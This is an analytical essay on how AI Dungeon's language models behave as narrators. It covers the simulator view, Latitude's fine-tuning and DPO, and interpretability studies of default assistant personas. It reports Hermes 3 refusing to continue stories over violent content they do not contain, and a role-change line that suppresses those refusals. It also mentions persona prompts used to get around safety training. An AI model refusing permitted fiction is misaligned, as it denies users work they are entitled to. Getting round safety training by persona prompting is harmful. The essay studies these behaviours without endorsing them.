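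The essay's argument about training does not rely on experience with the game. During its original training, GPT predicts the next token of texts that people have already written. It never acts on its own output, so training does not reward it for changing what comes later. Janus concluded that better prediction need not produce an agent with a goal, and that a good enough predictor could write agents with any goal. A model's ability limits how well its characters can plan, though a strong model can still write foolish ones.

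This is a strong argument about what training rewards but weaker evidence about what the network has become, since a network could learn an aim that training never directly rewarded. Janus recognised this possibility and left open how to test for it. Long sessions could not rule it out, because a hidden aim might affect only a few choices and the player was choosing which branches to continue throughout.

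The simulator view still explains the early games better than the idea that the model is one speaker with fixed wishes. It explains why the same model can produce opposite characters, why its skills vary with the prompt, and why it writes plots in which the hero's plans fail. The later paper by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds reaches a similar conclusion, but two of its three authors also wrote the multiverse paper, so its support is not fully independent. Critics soon disputed this view, arguing that a model can predict text well without simulating the process that produced it.

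## AI Dungeon on models trained to be assistants

Base models, the kind that inspired the simulator view, are now a minority in AI Dungeon. Most models on the game's current menu were trained as assistants before Latitude got them, or derive from a model that had such training. Players still type an action and read what happens next, so the game allows a rough comparison between base models and models that developers have trained toward one character. It is rough because the newer menu's models also differ in age and can read far more of the story.

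AI Dungeon changed models gradually. Its page *About our Basic AI Models* described Griffin, which still ran on GPT-J, as one of the game's more "unexpected" models, whose replies might need more retries and editing. According to *AI Versions and Updates*, Latitude added Mixtral for subscribers and MythoMax, a storytelling version of Meta's Llama 2, for everyone in December 2023. The current guide, *AI Models and their Differences*, lists models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, along with Latitude's fine-tuned versions of models like these.

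### How a default character gets into a story

In one common form of assistant training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the preferred one more likely. The prompts range from recipes to tax questions, but the preferred replies tend to sound like the same sort of speaker, one who is polite, cooperative and careful. After enough comparisons, the model will most likely write as that speaker even when the prompt doesn't describe a speaker.

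Fine-tuning had made Count Grey likely to appear in much the same way, but players could recognise him by name. An assistant's manner can affect a story without an assistant appearing in it. For example, a character who is named and dressed as a villain may give up his plan when the hero asks nicely.

A small shift in the odds can take the danger out of a game. If a leap across a chasm kills the hero 20% of the time, a player who makes ten leaps has an 89% chance of dying at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each leap is fatal only 1% of the time, that chance is just under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A single safe landing would look natural in either game.

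*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* lists over-compliance among the known problems with language models as game masters, because a narrator that accepts everything the player proposes can let the story veer off course. But agreement alone is weak evidence that a model was trained to be an assistant. JJ, the peasant's sister in the 2019 game, mostly agreed with whatever the player last told her, even though GPT-2 had not been trained to please users.

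### Wayfarer

Latitude responded by training a harsher narrator. In the notes it published with the first Wayfarer model in January 2025, the company wrote that players kept saying modern models were too nice to let them fail or die. Latitude accepted that a chatbot should be helpful, but argued that stories need conflict and games need opposition, and that training from human ratings had steered most models away from both. Latitude's *About Our Free AI Models* says that in Wayfarer Small's stories "failure is always possible".

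To make the training data, Latitude had two language models play through scenarios from AI Dungeon. One wrote as the narrator and the other as the player, and neither could see the other's instructions, so the player could surprise the narrator. Each session ended when it reached about 8,000 tokens or the hero died. Latitude wanted these stories to be pessimistic to counteract the cheerful tone of current models.

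Latitude fine-tuned Wayfarer Small from a 12-billion-parameter base model by Mistral. Wayfarer Large starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. According to *Wayfarer Large 70B Llama 3.3* (2025), the model's page on the hosting service OpenRouter, Wayfarer Large's training data combined adventures, role-play and "instructive fiction".

The two Wayfarers are an imperfect test of a base model against an assistant-trained one, because they differ in size and language models wrote training stories for the small one too. If those models had assistant training, the small Wayfarer may have picked up some of their habits from the stories. Latitude has the same difficulty with Muse, a model that specialises in relationships. Muse learned partly from stories by several leading models, and Latitude then trained it further to remove "AI clichés".

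More is public about how Latitude trained Harbinger, the next model in the Wayfarer line. AI Dungeon's *Harbinger-24B* describes two stages of training on top of an assistant-trained Mistral model. Latitude first fine-tuned the model on text adventures and role-play, which it had rewritten to remove clichés, and on a small set of ordinary instructions. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, with pairs that reflected users' preferences.

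DPO looks at how the odds between the two replies change during training. If a model at first gives a fatal fall a probability of 0.01 and a lucky escape 0.04, the odds are 1 to 4. If training brings both to 0.02, the odds are even, which is four times what they were. In the simplest version of the formula, the model now prefers the fall with probability:

4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

Training pushes this number toward 1 for every pair in which the fall was the better reply. The method makes a model gentler or harsher depending on which replies are marked as better in the pairs.

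Latitude also tried DPO on Nova, another model it built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Meta had already used DPO on the Llama model, and AI Dungeon's *Nova-70B-Llama-3.3* reports that combining the two produced a "noticeably worse" model. Meta's earlier training may have been hard to override, though one failed attempt could have many causes.

The Harbinger page includes a sample game that ends after one turn, when the player peers into the darkness and the narrator answers that a grue has eaten them. Grues are the monsters that live in the dark in Zork.

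Fine-tuning changed Wayfarer's default to a world that Latitude's guide describes as "overly pessimistic", where people generally aren't very nice. For a quiet story, the guide suggests removing the words "dungeon master" from the instructions, because they prompt the model to introduce problems, and adding phrases such as "slice of life" or "nonviolent". It warns that these changes may not work.

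Latitude fine-tuned both Nova and Wayfarer Large from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. An experimenter could give all three models the same dangerous openings and count how often the player's character dies, to see how much Latitude's training changed that rate.

### The habits players learn to correct

The guide answers common complaints about each model with lines that players can add to their instructions:

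| Model | Habit | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Writes dialogue for the player's character | Forbid it by name in the Author's Note |
| Nova | Has characters ask one setup question after another | Ask for conversation about actual topics |
| Hermes 3 | Refuses to continue, or becomes sentimental | Call it a storytelling assistant, and let characters be cruel |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Has characters contradict the player | Tell it to assume that the player is right |
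| DeepSeek V3 | Makes characters sarcastic or rough with people they love | Describe how they show affection |

Refusals are the clearest sign in a story that the model was trained to be an assistant. A smuggler might refuse to carry a parcel, but only a speaker outside the fiction would apologise for being uncomfortable "continuing this story". Hermes 3, which the company Nous Research made from Llama 3.1, sometimes refuses to continue a story, citing violent or mature content that the story doesn't contain.

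The source of Hermes's refusals is less clear. According to the guide, they come from the underlying model, but its technical notes list that model as the base version of Llama 3.1, not the assistant-trained "Instruct" version. If the notes are right, the refusals came either from Nous Research's training data or from conversations with AI assistants in the web text used to train Llama. A recent base model may therefore have learned how an assistant talks before any assistant training, which GPT-3 had far less opportunity to do in 2020.

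According to the guide, telling the largest Hermes that it is an unrestricted storytelling assistant instead of a dungeon master removes nearly all the refusals. The new line changes the role and gives permission at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which matters. One sentence in the prompt can apparently suppress refusals that persisted after Nous Research tried to train them out.

Other habits have little to do with assistant training. GPT-2 wrote the player's moves in 2019 because it had learned to predict both sides of the game, and Muse may do so for the same reason. Wayfarer, by contrast, had not learned to act for the player, and the guide warns that asking it to will probably make the story slower and more repetitive.

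DeepSeek's characters contradict the player, grip each other hard enough to bruise, and turn into caricatures of a single trait, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistant training makes everyone in a story nice. If DeepSeek keeps making a player's character clumsy, the guide suggests writing that she is graceful and never trips. Assistant training is likely to give a model some default way of writing characters, but developers use different data and methods, so the defaults differ. The guide collects complaints without counting them, so it doesn't show how common these habits are.

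The guide also says that a player's first retries with most models tend to be similar because the software generates them at the same time. Timing alone is an unconvincing explanation, since independent draws from the same probabilities vary just as much whether they happen together or an hour apart. A better explanation is that these models concentrate probability on fewer words. In the earlier example of the chest, a reroll almost never repeated a ten-token reply. If the three words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 instead, two draws of a single token would match 82% of the time, and all ten tokens would match 13% of the time.

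Assistant training often narrows a model's choices. Getting the same answer from a character in 20 rerolls would have been striking in 2020, but today that answer may be a stock phrase.

Dynamic Small, the option for beginners, switches at random between several models to make the stories less repetitive. Latitude does not name the models, so players don't know which one they are reading. A different model can write an innkeeper's lines each time he speaks, so any consistency in his character has to come from the text given to all the models.

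### Looking for the default inside the model

Players can only infer a model's default character from what it writes. Researchers with access to its internals can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three assistant-trained models play 275 characters. One of the models was Llama 3.3 70B, the parent of Wayfarer Large. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. Roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as consultants and analysts, were at one end, and ghosts and hermits were near the other.

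The researchers calculated the axis by subtracting the characters' average activations from the assistant's. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the assistant's average is (4, 1) and the characters' average is (1, 1), then:

(4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0)

Only the first number gives a character's position on the axis. A pirate at (2, 6) and a monk at (2, −3) are equally far from the assistant along the axis, although they have little else in common. The axis measures how much a model is behaving like its default, and it leaves out many other differences between characters.

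When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations away from the assistant persona, the models became more likely to claim to be someone else. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The models also drifted from the assistant persona in ordinary conversation when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature, but stayed close to it while helping with code. The researchers concluded that training ties a model to its default persona only loosely. When they limited this drift in the activations, the models gave roughly half as many harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around their safety training.

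The drift makes it harder to learn about a model by interviewing it. Players in 2020 liked to ask GPT-3's characters what they were and how they felt about it. Such questions can move an assistant-trained model away from the default behavior the interviewer wants to observe.

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), measures single traits instead of a whole character. The researchers gave each of two small assistant-trained models opposite instructions, for example to be evil or to avoid being evil, and subtracted the average activations under the second instruction from those under the first. They did the same for flattery and for making things up. Adding the resulting direction for a trait to a model's activations made that trait stronger in its replies.

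They then varied the prompts and measured the activations just before each reply began. The position along the direction correlated with how strongly the reply showed the trait, at between 0.75 and 0.83, which means it accounted for 56% to 69% of the variation. Most of that came from differences between kinds of prompt, and the measurement was much less informative about replies to similar prompts. So a prompt can measurably shift a model's temperament before the model starts writing, but much about how strongly the reply will show the trait is still undecided at that point.

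*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation: a model learns to write many characters during its original training, and assistant training then selects one of them and refines it. This keeps much of the simulator view but gives one character priority. The paper cites experiments in which a model that had learned to write insecure code also became hostile in unrelated conversations, as though the training had selected a worse character instead of teaching one bad habit. If that is right, training on grim stories might have made Wayfarer harsher outside games too. Asking it for advice about a quarrel with a friend would be an easy first check.

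These studies leave the players' conclusion about GPT-3 mostly intact, since GPT-3 had no assistant training and so no assistant character to return to. But Lu and colleagues found a related direction in base models, where it favoured helpful people such as consultants and coaches, so the material for the assistant character existed before assistant training.

The description "no character of its own" no longer fits the models in today's game. They have a default character that researchers can locate, measure and change. None of the measurements shows that this default pursues aims through other characters. A wizard written by Llama 3.3 may be more courteous than one written by GPT-3 without secretly sharing any of an assistant's aims.

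### A narrator with an archivist

Fine-tuning a model's style of narration does not improve its memory. Forgetting, a frequent problem in the 2019 game, has eased mainly because context windows are longer. If an exchange takes 200 tokens, the 4,000 tokens that free players get with Wayfarer Small 2 hold 20 exchanges, and the 128,000 that the most expensive subscriptions offer with some models hold 640. A model can still overlook or contradict a fact in its context window.

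*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI* tested another remedy, dividing the work. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark built two versions of the game ChatRPG. The first relied on prompts alone. In the second, a narrator told the story while a separate "archivist" helped keep track of the game world.

The second version used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing a thought, using a tool and reading the result. The paper's example is a question about the speed of the third-fastest sea animal in kilometres per hour. The model looks up a list of speeds, picks the swordfish at 60 miles per hour, sends that figure to a converter and answers 97. In a game, the same loop lets a narrator check a record before describing a scene, instead of relying on what seems likely.

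Eight people tried the first version in a pilot study and were mostly willing to play again. Twelve people then compared both versions in longer sessions. They preferred the second and rated it higher for intelligence, flow and immersion, and it also made them more curious.

Twelve people is a small sample. If they chose between two equally good games by tossing a coin, nine or more would pick the same one about 15% of the time. Higher ratings on several measures make luck less likely, although the same 12 people gave all of them. The second version also changed the whole structure of the system, so the archivist may not have caused the improvement. Players can also feel immersed in a story even when the system loses track of an item such as a sword, so counting contradictions between the record and the narration would test memory more directly.

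### Voyage

Latitude has since built Voyage, a commercial game based on a similar idea. The company launched it in an expanded test in April 2026 and opened it to the public in August. Players describe a world in ordinary language and then play in it. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reported that the game uses Google's Gemini models.

The important difference between Voyage and AI Dungeon is a program called the World Engine. GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* reports that the engine tracks health, inventory, currency, geography and relationships over thousands of turns and enforces the rules. The engine is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always gives the same result. Latitude spent five years and built six prototypes to develop it. The company has returned to the approach of Zork, which also kept its world in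 a database.

Storing the game world's facts in a program should fix the failures that occur when the model loses those facts or the player talks it into changing them. If a player has 30 coins and a sword costs 50, the program can refuse the sale whatever the player says. A wound stays on record after the fight has left the context window, and a merchant's stored opinion of the player can remain low 400 turns after the player robbed him. The engine also deals with part of the problem that led to Wayfarer. An agreeable model may write a miraculous recovery, but that doesn't change the game state if the engine has already reduced the hero's health to zero.

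The software still has to turn free text into changes in the record, which is harder than interpreting Zork's limited commands. When a player types "I leave my boots as a deposit and promise to come back", the software must decide who has the boots, whether a sale took place and what the merchant now thinks. Even if it got 99% of actions right, few games would reach 200 turns without an error in the record.

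An error in the database can also do more damage than one in the prose. When GPT-2 got a fact wrong, the mistake eventually dropped out of the prompt, but a false database entry comes back every time the software consults it.

The engine cannot preserve a fact that its record doesn't include. Tomas the ferryman stays one-eyed only if the software stores that kind of detail or some other note of his appearance survives. The model can also contradict a correct record, as happened occasionally in the PAYADOR story game.

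The record also cannot settle matters of judgement. It can store a guard's loyalty as a number, but a model may still have to judge whether the player's speech was moving enough to change it, and an assistant-trained model may accept weak speeches. The model also produces stale phrases, refusals and conversations that sound like interviews, which the record will not prevent.

Latitude advertises characters who "develop their own motivations", and Walton calls them autonomous agents with memory. A guard who hates the player for a thousand turns would look more like a person than Gruz, the space marine who could not remember whether he or the prince was in command. But if the software stores the hatred in a database and adds it to every prompt, its persistence is evidence about the World Engine and very little evidence about Gemini. To find out what the model contributes, an experimenter would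 have to delete the entry and check whether the guard still hates the player.
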